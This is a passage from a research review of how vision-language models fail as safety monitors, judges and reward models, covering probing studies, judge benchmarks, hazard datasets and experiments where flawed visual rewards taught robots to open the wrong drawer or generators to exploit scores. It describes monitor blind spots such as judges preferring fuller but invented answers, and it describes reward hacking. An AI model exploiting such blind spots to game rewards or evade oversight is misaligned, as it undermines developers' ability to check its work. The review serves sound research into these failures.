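If the model gives the intact helmet a 0.9 probability of being safe and the cracked one 0.1, and patching raises the cracked helmet's probability to 0.7, recovery is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. High recovery means that the replaced vectors carry the information that determines the verdict at that layer.

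In the early layers, the vectors of the edited region carry much of the verdict. Patching them gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of randomly chosen image vectors. In the middle layers, the verdict moves to the text after the image (the request and a few formatting tokens). It reaches the final position at what the researchers call the handoff layer and stays there. In the three main models, this layer is 54% to 70% of the way through the language model. All eight models in the study, which range from 3 to 32 billion parameters, have a handoff layer.

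The researchers blocked attention between positions and found that the text is a necessary step between the image and the verdict. At least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained when they stopped the final position from attending to the image vectors, but only 24% to 56% remained when they stopped the text after the image from attending to them.

They then examined 59 pairs in which the model had confirmed the hazard but judged both pictures safe. The vectors of the edited region differed between the two pictures as much as in correctly judged pairs, but the vectors of the text after the image differed only 9% to 20% as much. When the same models received the perception question instead, that figure rose to between 75% and 85%. So the models can transfer information about the hazard from the image to the text, but they mostly don't under the safety instruction.

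Strengthening this step recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards. The researchers estimated which image vectors would push the text most towards "unsafe" and multiplied the text's attention weights for the top 10% by 32. This also raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180, but it produced false alarms on 15 of 142 safe images that the models had previously accepted. Shifting the decision threshold towards "unsafe" recovered only 18 hazards, with 12 new false alarms, so the gain doesn't come only from a greater tendency to answer "unsafe".

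The study gives strong evidence about the stage at which these models miss a hazard, but it uses "perceived" in a narrow sense, because the perception question names the hazard. Confirming a crack when asked about it is easier than noticing it while judging a request to go cycling, and an overseer usually has to notice hazards without being prompted. Some pairs also depend on social norms. In one, the request is to send a traveller to secondary screening, and the unsafe picture shows the traveller in a turban. A model can see the turban and still not regard the request as discriminatory, which is a failure of judgement rather than of vision. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first.

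The hazards were also fairly large. The edited regions, including a small margin, cover 0.36% to 17.6% of the picture. The worker's head in the scaffold example covers about 0.03% of the resized frame, a twelfth of the smallest region in the benchmark.

### Hazards too small or too distant for the encoder

The encoder's failures are clearest when size varies. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs with fewer than four billion parameters, one of them in two versions, on sets of driving-simulator scenes. The scenes in each set differ in only one respect: whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many there are, which of a truck's indicators is flashing, which side of the road a pedestrian is on, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle faces. The researchers placed each object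 at distances from 5 to 50 metres and trained probes on every layer from the encoder to the end of the language model.

At 5 to 20 metres, the probes detected the presence of an object almost perfectly from the middle of the encoder onwards. They did worse at 30 to 50 metres, and this gap arose inside the encoder. A traffic barrel 30 metres away covers only 34 × 43 pixels of a 1,920 × 1,080 frame. The language model's middle layers made distant objects somewhat easier to detect but didn't close the gap. At 20 metres or more, the encoders kept too little information about the truck's indicators for the language model to recover the answer. Additional training on spatial reasoning or driving made little difference to these patterns.

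The same data contain clear utilisation failures. At 5 metres, a probe on InternVL3.5's final position identified the flashing indicator almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were close to chance. Some models also encoded a bicycle's direction well at short range, but the information was lost in the language model before the final position. Theodoridis and colleagues call the second case a perceptual failure, because they use the term for any information missing at the last layer. Under the definitions used here it is a utilisation failure, because the encoder captured the direction. Counts of perceptual and utilisation failures are therefore hard to compare across papers.

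It is harder to tell which part of the model fails on the pedestrian's direction. Probes did poorly at almost every stage, which suggests that the problem starts in the encoder. But the researchers averaged the patch vectors over the whole image, or over each half, before probing, and this may have removed the detail they needed. Gopinath and colleagues did recover rotation accurately from encoder outputs.

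An encoder can fail to represent an object for reasons other than being trained on captions. A pedestrian 50 metres away occupies few patches whatever the training objective, so an encoder trained without captions would probably struggle too. To attribute the failure to the objective, researchers would need to show that encoders with the same resolution but different objectives differ in how well they represent the same distant pedestrian.

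### How captions may teach a language model to ignore the image

Captions influence the encoder, but VLM developers also use them to train the connector and often the language model, and there too the loss depends only on the words in the text. Contrasting the encoder's training with the language model's overlooks this shared influence.

A frozen encoder may give a bare head and a helmeted head clearly different vectors. If the captions for building sites never mention headgear, training doesn't directly connect that difference to the word "helmet". Captions that do mention headgear help little when the preceding words already make "helmet" predictable. The language model can do well on such data by using the image for the general scene and its knowledge of text for the rest. When the model is later asked about headgear in an oversight task, it may not have learned to use the encoder's vectors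 to answer.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that vision and language models organise concepts differently, so learning to connect some concepts doesn't automatically connect the others. A VLM can then fail to recognise a concept that both its encoder and its language model represent, if that concept was absent from the paired images and text used in fine-tuning. The paper proposes this as a common cause of several failures that persist in very capable models, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken.

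Other results fit this account. A few thousand examples were enough for Fu and colleagues' language models to start using vectors that had been available all along, and Zhang needed to change only a tiny share of the parameters. Brown and colleagues found that introducing images late was harmful, which also suggests that a language model that has learned to predict from text alone is less able to use images later. However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of the captions. Examples of a task teach its format as well as its visual content, and late exposure to images is a different problem from captions that omit details.

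If captions do affect both parts, finding that most errors are utilisation failures would rule out the encoder's objective as the cause of many of them, but it would not rule out training on captions. The effect of captions on both parts would also offer another explanation for the correlation that Tong and colleagues found between CLIP's errors and those of VLMs. CLIP and VLMs could be weak on the same visual patterns because both learned from text that seldom mentions them, even where the VLM's encoder encodes those patterns.

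To test whether omissions in captions cause utilisation failures, researchers could attach two copies of one language model to the same frozen encoder. Both copies would train on equally long captions of the same photographs, but only the first copy's captions would mention headgear. Both would then receive the same brief training in answering questions, with no questions about headgear. A probe on the shared encoder would find the bare head equally often in both cases. If only the first model could answer questions about helmets, the omission would have caused the second model's failures.

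## Judges and reward models tested on visual errors

Most experiments on what VLMs perceive use direct questions about a picture. A judge, however, has to find errors in another model's answer or image, often with no hint about where to look. Several studies from 2026 measured how often judges miss visual errors, and a few also examined how those misses affect training.

### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

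In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good outputs and checked whether judges noticed. They started from 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators. Gemini models produced an answer or a picture for each and then made altered versions. In an altered text, a dalmatian might become a labrador, or three dogs become five. In an altered image, a shadow might point towards the light, or a shop sign read "COEFEE". Human annotators checked the alterations and rejected those that were too obvious. The benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered outputs. About 3,100 contain one of some 40 types of error, and the other 992 contain a harmless change such as a paraphrase.

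The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, and they evaluated outputs in three ways. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one output at a time and misses an error if it gives the original and the altered version the same score. In pairwise comparison, it misses the error unless it picks only the original. In reference-guided scoring, it has the original as a reference answer and misses the error if it gives the altered version full marks. Some prompts also required separate verdicts on several axes, such as visual grounding and completeness.

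The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four judges. The last two columns show how often a harmless change left the score or verdict unchanged, so higher is better there.

| Method | Errors missed, text about images (%) | Errors missed, generated images (%) | Harmless changes without effect, text (%) | Harmless changes without effect, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain prompt | 32.3–44.1 | 46.2–54.8 | 43.1–50.0 | 54.7–68.3 |
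| Single answer, set axes | 24.6–33.3 | 33.0–46.5 | 26.3–42.5 | 43.0–60.2 |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1–22.8 | 31.5–36.1 | 12.8–18.3 | 20.3–35.1 |
| Pairwise, set axes | 11.6–15.7 | 17.7–25.9 | 12.3–22.2 | 11.4–19.0 |
| Reference-guided | 15.1–21.8 | 21.7–30.0 | 17.3–26.1 | 30.4–35.9 |

Single-answer scoring is the most common method in practice and missed the most errors. On text, all four judges missed more errors with a general rubric that had no axes than with the plain prompt, though for two of them the difference was less than a point.

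When judges scored written answers about images one at a time, they did worst on errors of visual grounding (wrong objects, attributes or positions) and semantic interpretation (such as calling a kimono a sari). In generated images, they had the most trouble with violations of physics and common sense, even when they could compare two images. They most easily caught faults that affect a whole scene, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon.

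More reasoning had mixed effects. When judges scored single answers on axes, a higher reasoning setting helped with text about images, but the medium setting worked best for generated images. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally made the judges worse.

Khan and colleagues also looked for scoring failures, in which a judge mentions an error but doesn't act on it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of an error. Counting those mentions as detections reduced the misses only slightly, though more for single-answer scoring than for pairwise comparison. In most missed cases, then, the explanation didn't mention the error either.

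### Scores that also change when nothing is wrong

A low miss rate is weak evidence that a judge detects errors if its score moves just as often after a harmless change. With the plain single-answer prompt, one judge kept its score for 41.6% of the errors in text and for 43.1% of the harmless changes, so a changed score was almost no evidence of an error. The gap was larger for generated images, at 9 to 14 points across the four judges. The measure also ignores whether the score rose or fell, so a judge that raised its score after an error would get credit for detecting it. The true miss rates for single-answer scoring may be higher than those in the table.

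The results for pairwise comparison are harder to interpret. With set axes, the judges failed to choose the original over the altered image in 18% to 26% of the pairs with an error, but in only 11% to 19% of the pairs with a harmless change. If both figures use the measure that the paper describes, the judges chose the original more often when the altered version was equally good, so something other than the planted error must have influenced them. Editing the originals may have left small defects in the altered images, but the study didn't test this.

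Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison on set axes as the most reliable method. Their data support this for developers who mainly want to catch errors, but single-answer scoring was better at separating errors in images from harmless changes, which matters to developers who also care about false alarms. The pairs they tested are also easier than those a judge would see during training, where both candidates usually have flaws.

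### A preference for the fuller answer

Pairwise judges can also choose without relying much on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image from the judge's input and measured how often the judge still agreed with human preferences. GPT-4o's agreement fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. None of the six models tested this way lost more than about four points, and two did slightly better without the image on one benchmark.

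The researchers attribute this to what they call informativeness bias, a preference for the answer with more detail and explanation. In one example, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the name. The other was an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that it couldn't tell.

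To measure the bias, they split the human preferences into two groups and compared the judge's accuracy:

bias = accuracy when people preferred the fuller answer − accuracy when people preferred the less full answer

GPT-4o was 85.3% accurate when the fuller answer was correct and 26.3% accurate when it was wrong, a bias of 59 points. Guessing would have been right half the time. The fuller answer was wrong in only 32% of the benchmark, which kept the overall score respectable. When the researchers balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Length accounts for part of the effect, because fuller answers tend to be longer, but GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points when the answers were of similar length.

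GPT-4o also labeled which answer in each pair was fuller, so its own judgments helped define the groups, which may have inflated its bias score. But other models showed the same bias, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 40.6 points. Everything in this study dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be less affected.

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first corrects each candidate answer against the image, removing claims it can't verify. It then merges the corrected answers into a single reference and compares the original candidates with it. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its accuracy on the difficult group from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. A simpler version, in which the judge wrote its own answer and used that as the reference, lowered overall accuracy slightly because the judge rejected correct details that its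 own answer lacked.

### Judging help for blind users

A person who can't see the picture can't check whether a more detailed answer is true. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers meant to help blind and low-vision people. The answers described video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote correct answers to include one or two of 12 kinds of failure. One rewritten answer left out a seating area and wrongly claimed that the path was safe.

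The judge had to identify the kind of failure and could give two answers. With one planted failure, GPT-5.4 was right 52.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, and the best of five smaller open models 24.6%. Two random guesses would be right 16.7% of the time. With two planted failures, GPT-5.4 named both in 20.6% of cases.

Naming the exact kind of failure is harder than noticing that something is wrong. When GPT-5.4 only had to choose between the correct answer and a flawed one, it picked the correct answer in both orders for 65.4% of pairs, compared with 25% for random picks. In the remaining pairs, about a third of the total, it chose the flawed answer both times or changed its choice with the order.

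Even the two strongest judges had trouble detecting when an answer left out necessary evidence, contradicted itself or failed to ask for clarification. A judge can find a contradiction from the text alone, so poor vision can't explain why it misses one. But to catch an omission, it has to notice something in the video that the answer never mentions.

In 94.2% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the benchmark's reference answer in both presentation orders. Zhao and colleagues treat this as bias, but the figure probably overstates the bias because some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been better. Even so, a model trained on these verdicts would learn to write more like GPT-5.4, whether or not that helped blind users.

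### Robot attempts that never succeeded

To judge a robot's work, a model has to decide whether something physically happened. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on this by having them watch 2,831 clips of robots and rate, from 1 to 5, how fully each robot had carried out its instruction. Compared with scores that human annotators had verified, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data, by 0.91.

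Some of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's individual mistakes were obvious. In one clip, a robot told to pull out a drawer never gripped the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave a 2 when a robot did open the drawer. It also gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel.

Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the clip with the closed drawer. It correctly identified the box, the handle and a can of green beans in the background, but also reported that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. They suggest that the model filled in a typical course of events from partial evidence. That would be a utilisation failure if the encoder had recorded the gap between gripper and handle, but they did not probe the encoder.

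*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on simulated robots' attempts to pick up an object from a cluttered scene. The judges had to say how each attempt ended. The researchers sorted 611 attempts into five outcomes: success, no contact with any object, contact with the wrong object, a collision with clutter, and a failed grasp of the right object. No judge correctly classified more than 63.1% of any one robot policy's attempts, and the best average over three policies was 51.6%. A judge that always answered "no contact" would have scored 29%.

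Two Google models made nearly opposite mistakes:

| Actual outcome | Attempts | Gemini 3.1: "success" | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6: "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 92 | 77 | 12 |
| Failed grasp of the right object | 159 | 74 | 8 |
| No contact with any object | 177 | 22 | 0 |
| Wrong object | 157 | 10 | 1 |
| Collision with clutter | 26 | 10 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 also reported some form of contact in 90 of the 177 attempts in which the gripper touched nothing. A developer who used its "success" label as a reward would reward 116 failures along with 77 successes. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the developer would reward only nine failures but would withhold the reward from 80 of the 92 successes.

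The small number of frames is a simpler possible cause of these errors than the encoder or the language model. Each judge received only eight frames from the attempt, and the decisive contact may have happened between two of them. More thinking can't recover a moment missing from the frames, and higher thinking settings did not improve either Gemini model's average.

### When a flawed judge trains another model

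A reward affects training only through differences in score. Suppose a model in training writes two descriptions of the scaffold photograph. One mentions the worker without a helmet, and the other claims that everyone has one. If the reward model gives both 8 out of 10, training doesn't favor the true description. If the false description is more detailed and gets a 9 instead, training favors it.

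Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, work out when this happens. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under such a penalty, the best possible result of training changes the share p of each outcome k according to its score r:

new pₖ = pₖ · exp(rₖ / β) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(rⱼ / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 17% of its attempts, the wrong drawer in 14% and no drawer in 69%, and that these outcomes always score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the shares become 31%, 23% and 46%. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than the right one, because most of the attempts it replaces score lower still. A developer who tracks only the success rate would see it nearly double.

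The experiment gave a similar result. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At first, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with different rewards. Robometer and RoboReward 8B are learned reward models that score video, while the completion signal comes directly from the simulator. The table shows changes in percentage points.

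| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 95% interval for the completion signal's effect on wrong-drawer failures includes zero. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same throughout, so the learned rewards caused the increase. For the last row, the researchers re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the increase almost disappeared.

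They also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Robometer scores a randomly drawn success above a randomly drawn failure 85% of the time. That figure drops to 53.9%, hardly better than chance, for wrong-drawer failures, the one kind that training went on to amplify. These had little effect on the average because they made up only about 17% of all failures, and the overall figure implies that Robometer was right about 91% of the time on the rest.

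In a second task, a robot had to stack a particular cube while a decoy cube sat nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would lead Robometer to reinforce stacking the decoy. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not rise in the other two.

Training with a VLM's rewards can also fail outright. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only a VLM's verdicts as the reward. The VLM often reported success too early, and the robot collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. On a real arm, Lee and colleagues found that rewards from models helped, but less than human rewards. Training with human rewards raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 90%, while Gemini Robotics-ER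 1.5 raised it to 45% and their own RoboReward 8B to 80%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Similar effects occur in image generation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained on rewards for human preference or for matching the prompt produced pictures with visible defects that still scored highly. Combining several reward models helped only partly, but adding a small reward model that penalised such defects made the pictures more realistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generators that learned to cover pictures with gigantic text because the reward measured how well they rendered words.

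Learned visual rewards have therefore reinforced wrong-object actions in robots and defects in generated pictures. Nobody has shown the same for the errors in FOCUS or VIABLE. Khan et al. and Zhao et al. both warn that models trained using such judges could learn the errors the judges miss, but neither trained a model to test this. Whether a particular error would spread depends on how outputs containing it score relative to the outputs they would replace, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

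### Which of these errors could come from the encoder

None of these studies compared the same judge with two different encoders, so any link to contrastive pretraining is an inference. Several results suggest that errors arise after the encoder. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy on misleadingly full answers by 19 points without changing its encoder, so the encoder must already have supplied the evidence for many of those corrections. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes reward models that give the same robot footage contradictory scores for paraphrases of the same instruction. In a standard VLM, the encoder processes the frames without the instruction, so its output should be the same for every paraphrase.

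The wording of the prompt and the threshold for accepting an answer also affect how often a VLM mistakes failure for success. Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false reports of success by rewriting the VLM's instruction. In *VLAW* (2026), a Qwen3-VL reward model approved far fewer failed attempts when the researchers accepted a "yes" only if its probability exceeded 0.8. A higher threshold can also reject more real successes, so this doesn't prove that the model could distinguish successes from failures.

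Extra visual evidence helped somewhat. Zhao and colleagues gave judges the output of separate tools for detecting objects and estimating depth, along with a fixed sequence of checks. GPT-5.4's accuracy on single failures rose by 2 to 6 points. When they removed each part in turn from a smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, it lost 3.9 points without the tools and 8.7 without the sequence of checks. The tools may have supplied details that the encoder missed, or put details it had captured into words that the language model could use more easily.

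Errors in position, small attributes and contact are the most likely to be representation failures, since CLIP-type encoders often confuse pictures that differ in these ways. Lee and colleagues built the reward model RoboReward 8B from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose encoder descends from SigLIP 2, and kept that encoder frozen. Training only the later parts cut the average error from 0.89 to 0.67 points, so a good deal of the original error did not come from the encoder. The training data also included clips paired with instructions about an object that the robot had not handled. Yet RoboReward 8B made robots open the wrong drawer more often in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. The frozen encoder may not distinguish the two drawers well enough, or the training data may have included too few examples of two similar objects side by side.

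This is unusually easy to test in the simulator. Researchers could train a probe on pairs of frames that differ only in which drawer is open. If the probe failed, they could retrain the reward model with a comparable encoder pretrained with a different objective and see whether the robot still learned to open the wrong drawer.

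## Hazards and harmful images that safety monitors miss

Hazard monitors and guard models depend on many of the same visual details as judges, such as whether a gripper touches a handle. Researchers usually sort safety benchmarks by type of danger, such as fire or falls, but whether an encoder misses a hazard probably depends more on the kind of visual difference it has to detect. For example, a lit stove and an unlatched gate are different dangers, but both require the monitor to recognise the state of an object.

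### Benchmarks sorted by danger

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 66,668 questions and answers about indoor hazards in photographs, generated images, videos and panoramas. It sorts 12,720 labelled hazards into 12 groups.

| Hazard group | Labelled hazards | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 3,801 | Loose cords |
| Slips, trips and falls | 3,729 | Clutter on the floor |
| Fire and heat | 1,811 | Unattended cooking |
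| Falling or unstable objects | 1,466 | Furniture that could tip over |
| Sharp objects | 643 | Knives and exposed blades |
| Blocked exits and paths | 419 | Blocked escape routes |
| Other | 242 | Ambiguous hazards |
| Water and moisture | 171 | Leaks |
| Health and hygiene | 166 | Mould and damp |
| Chemicals, poison and gas | 156 | Medication or small items that someone could swallow |
| Children and vulnerable people | 71 | Objects that could fall on a child |
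| Machinery, tools and collisions | 45 | Poor visibility or glare |

Hazards in the same group can depend on quite different visual details. In the electrical group, recognizing a loose cord requires seeing a thin object, recognizing electricity near water requires judging distance, and recognizing an overloaded power strip partly requires counting plugs.

Yu and colleagues tested 22 VLMs from 2025 or earlier on 1,707 of the questions. They report accuracy by question format, not by hazard group, so their results don't show which hazards the models miss. The table shows five of the models. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

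| Model | Is there a hazard? (yes/no, %) | Which of four assessments is right? (%) | Open-ended accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 55.0 | 76.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 90.6 | 92.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.3 | 77.3 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 35.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than guessing on the yes/no questions but nearly matched the best model at describing hazards in its own words. Poor vision can't easily explain both results. The model may have had a different threshold for calling something a hazard than GPT-4o, which drafted the benchmark's answers. People checked only a sample of those answers for accuracy. Gemma 3 4B did badly in all three formats, but its scores don't carry over directly to the guards built on it, which had further training for different tasks.

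GPT-4o's grades also warrant caution. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on their data, its overall score on open-ended questions rose by 10.4 points when GPT-4o graded the answers but by only 2.4 when people did.

*Vision and Language* (2026) describes an alarm that uses CLIP to compare video frames with descriptions of road hazards. The paper scores how well the time the alarm is on overlaps with the time the hazard is present, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.318 for emergency scenes and 0.451 for road debris, among the lowest of all categories. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because debris is often small but emergency scenes usually aren't. Every version of the alarm went off in every video that contained a hazard, and the strictest version also went off in 30% of the videos without one.

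*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three VLMs on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. Each named the right category of hazard in fewer than 40% of the images. Accuracy on the timing of the risk ranged from 1.6% to 12.4%. Random guessing among 62 or fewer options would score above 1.6%, so the weakest model probably applied the timing labels differently than the people who wrote them intended.

### Absent protection and small details

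A monitor is likely to miss absent protective equipment for several reasons. Captions rarely mention what isn't there, and a language model may assign a high probability to a scaffold worker having a helmet. In the general test of hazardous scenes described earlier, models left most of the missing objects out of their descriptions. Resizing the image is a separate problem when the worker is far away.

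*AVA-VLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested construction monitors on distant workers. The baseline was a VLM fine-tuned for the study to answer directly from the whole photograph. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 62.0 for violations in general but only 16.0 for distant violations of protective-equipment rules.

The paper's model first examines a low-resolution version of the photograph and can then request a high-resolution crop of one region. It reached an F1 score of 75.1 overall and 63.6 on the distant violations, using less than a third as many image vectors as the baseline. This suggests that the encoder can represent missing equipment when the worker fills enough of its input. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the worker's size in the image, because the model also trained on worked examples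 of when to zoom in and how to use the crop. F1 scores also don't distinguish the baseline's misses from its false alarms.

The driving-simulator study described earlier is more direct evidence that size matters, because information about distant objects was already weak in the encoder. There is less evidence of a separate blind spot for missing equipment. A fair test would compare workers with and without helmets who appear the same size in the frame.

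### State, orientation and number

CLIP-type encoders often confuse pictures that differ in an object's state, direction or number, and their training captions seldom give exact counts. A monitor might therefore miss a cracked helmet, a vehicle facing the wrong way or a person still inside a building.

Two experiments described earlier tested states or directions in safety settings. In one, models that approved pictures of unsafe situations could usually confirm the hazard when asked, so most of those misses arose after the encoder. The other, in a driving simulator, did not establish whether the encoder captured the direction a pedestrian faced.

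The evidence on counting comes from the general benchmarks described earlier, where recent models often miscounted larger groups. An error of even one person would matter when a monitor checks whether everyone has left a building, but measuring how often that happens would require a test on evacuation footage.

### Distance and contact

An excavator's arm or bucket can hit a worker standing beside it but not one across the site. Captions rarely state distances, and this reporting bias should make monitors poor at judging them. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) found that monitors did judge distances poorly, but that false alarms were far more common than misses.

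Zhou removed all the workers from photographs of construction sites and pasted one worker back in, either near the excavator or far from it. This produced 355 pairs of images with the same worker, machine and background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B were then prompted to label each image "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Qwen labeled 85% of the near images hazardous, but also 76% of the far ones. Even when the worker was many machine lengths away, the rate fell only to about two thirds. Qwen labeled 11% of the images without a worker hazardous. InternVL labeled every image hazardous, including those without a worker.

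The models' scores did respond to distance. The near image got the higher hazard score in 79% of the pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. But adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the excavator did, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. Zhou concludes that the models have learned to associate the combination of worker and excavator with danger, and that this association affects their scores more than distance does.

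Probe results on the edited images support that account. Zhou measured how often a randomly chosen near image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one, where guessing would give 0.5. Qwen's own hazard score reached 0.68, and a probe inside its language model reached 0.82. The figures for InternVL were 0.63 and 0.91. Probes on Qwen's vision encoder reached only about 0.70, but Zhou averaged the vectors over the whole image, which removes much of the information about position.

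The results on unedited photographs are less clear. Zhou selected 70 in which a worker stood inside an excavator's operating radius and 70 in which the worker was outside it. Qwen flagged 65 of the violations but cleared only 8 of the safe scenes, and its scores barely separated the two groups. The probe trained on edited images also did no better than chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that Qwen encodes the distance in ordinary photographs, though a probe trained on such photographs might succeed. Either way, a monitor that flags nearly every image containing a worker and an excavator doesn't help reviewers find the dangerous ones.

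Contact is even harder to detect, because a touch and a near miss may differ by only a few pixels. The clearest evidence comes from the robot judges described earlier, one of which classified almost half of the failed grasps as successes.

### A safety score that responds to the scene

Even when a signal changes before an accident, the hazard may not have caused the change. Some researchers use CLIP to give a driving agent safety feedback during reinforcement learning. They compare each frame with captions about safe and dangerous driving and turn the similarities into a reward or a penalty. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined what one such score measures.

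The score uses a frozen CLIP encoder and eight captions. Four describe safe driving, such as "the racecar is making progress along the racing line", and four describe danger, such as "the car is colliding with obstacles". If s(safe) and s(danger) are the frame's average cosine similarities to the two groups, then

m = s(safe) − s(danger)

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin m of 0.02 gives a confidence κ of 0.76, and a margin of 0.01 gives 0.46. Because of the absolute value, a margin of −0.02 also gives 0.76, so a frame that clearly matched the danger captions would get high confidence too. In the racing simulator, from the driver's point of view, the margin was positive 99% of the time, so there κ falls when the safe captions lose their lead.

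Tetteh and Fleming first applied the score to driving agents that had never received it, so it could not have influenced their behaviour. They collected 130 contacts with obstacles over 180 episodes and compared the moments before each contact with contact-free moments in the same episode. About 20 steps before contact, κ dropped by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, then stayed level as the contact approached. The drop remained when they compared only moments with the nearest hazards at similar distances and in similar directions.

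The score therefore predicted contacts somewhat in advance, which a developer could easily mistake for hazard detection. Tetteh and Fleming propose another explanation. The captions all describe a car on a racetrack, and when a car drifts off course, its camera view starts to look less like that setting, perhaps before any obstacle is in sight.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A hazard detector should respond most strongly when a hazard is near, and its response should depend on the safety claims in the captions. The table shows how much the signal changed before contact, in standard deviations. The three comparisons use different sets of episodes, so figures can be compared only within each comparison.

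| Comparison | Condition | Change before contact |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest hazard | Nearest third of moments | −0.34 (interval includes zero) |
| | Farthest third of moments | −1.37 |
| Similarity to the safe captions | Original captions | −0.53 |
| | Negated, e.g. "not driving safely" | −0.51 |
| | Absurd, e.g. "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (interval barely includes zero) |
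| | Unrelated scenes, e.g. a bowl of fruit | +0.44 |
| Contrast between caption groups | Safe minus danger | −0.58 |
| | Average of all eight captions | −0.42 |

The signal was stronger when hazards were distant. Reversing the meaning of the safe captions made almost no difference, which fits CLIP's general difficulty with negation, but changing their subject reversed the effect. Individually, the captions that mention the car's position on the track showed clear drops, but the two that mention a collision without describing the track did not.

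The average score for all eight captions dropped 73% as much as the margin, so a score that doesn't distinguish safe captions from dangerous ones gives a similar warning. This doesn't mean that 73% of the margin comes from what the captions have in common, because subtracting one group from the other cancels that part.

The evidence has some gaps. Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between near and distant hazards. The division into safe and dangerous captions also had some effect, since it produced the third-largest drop of the 70 ways to split the eight captions into two equal groups. A larger CLIP encoder, which separates the two groups of captions better, showed rising similarity to the danger captions before contact. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat their other controls on that encoder, so it may detect hazards to some extent.

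The drop also depended on the camera's viewpoint. When the researchers rendered the same moments of the race from four viewpoints, they found a clear drop only in the driver's view. In another simulated task, the drop appeared only from overhead. A developer who moved the camera could lose the signal even if the agent drove the same way.

### Why a safer policy doesn't show that the score detects hazards

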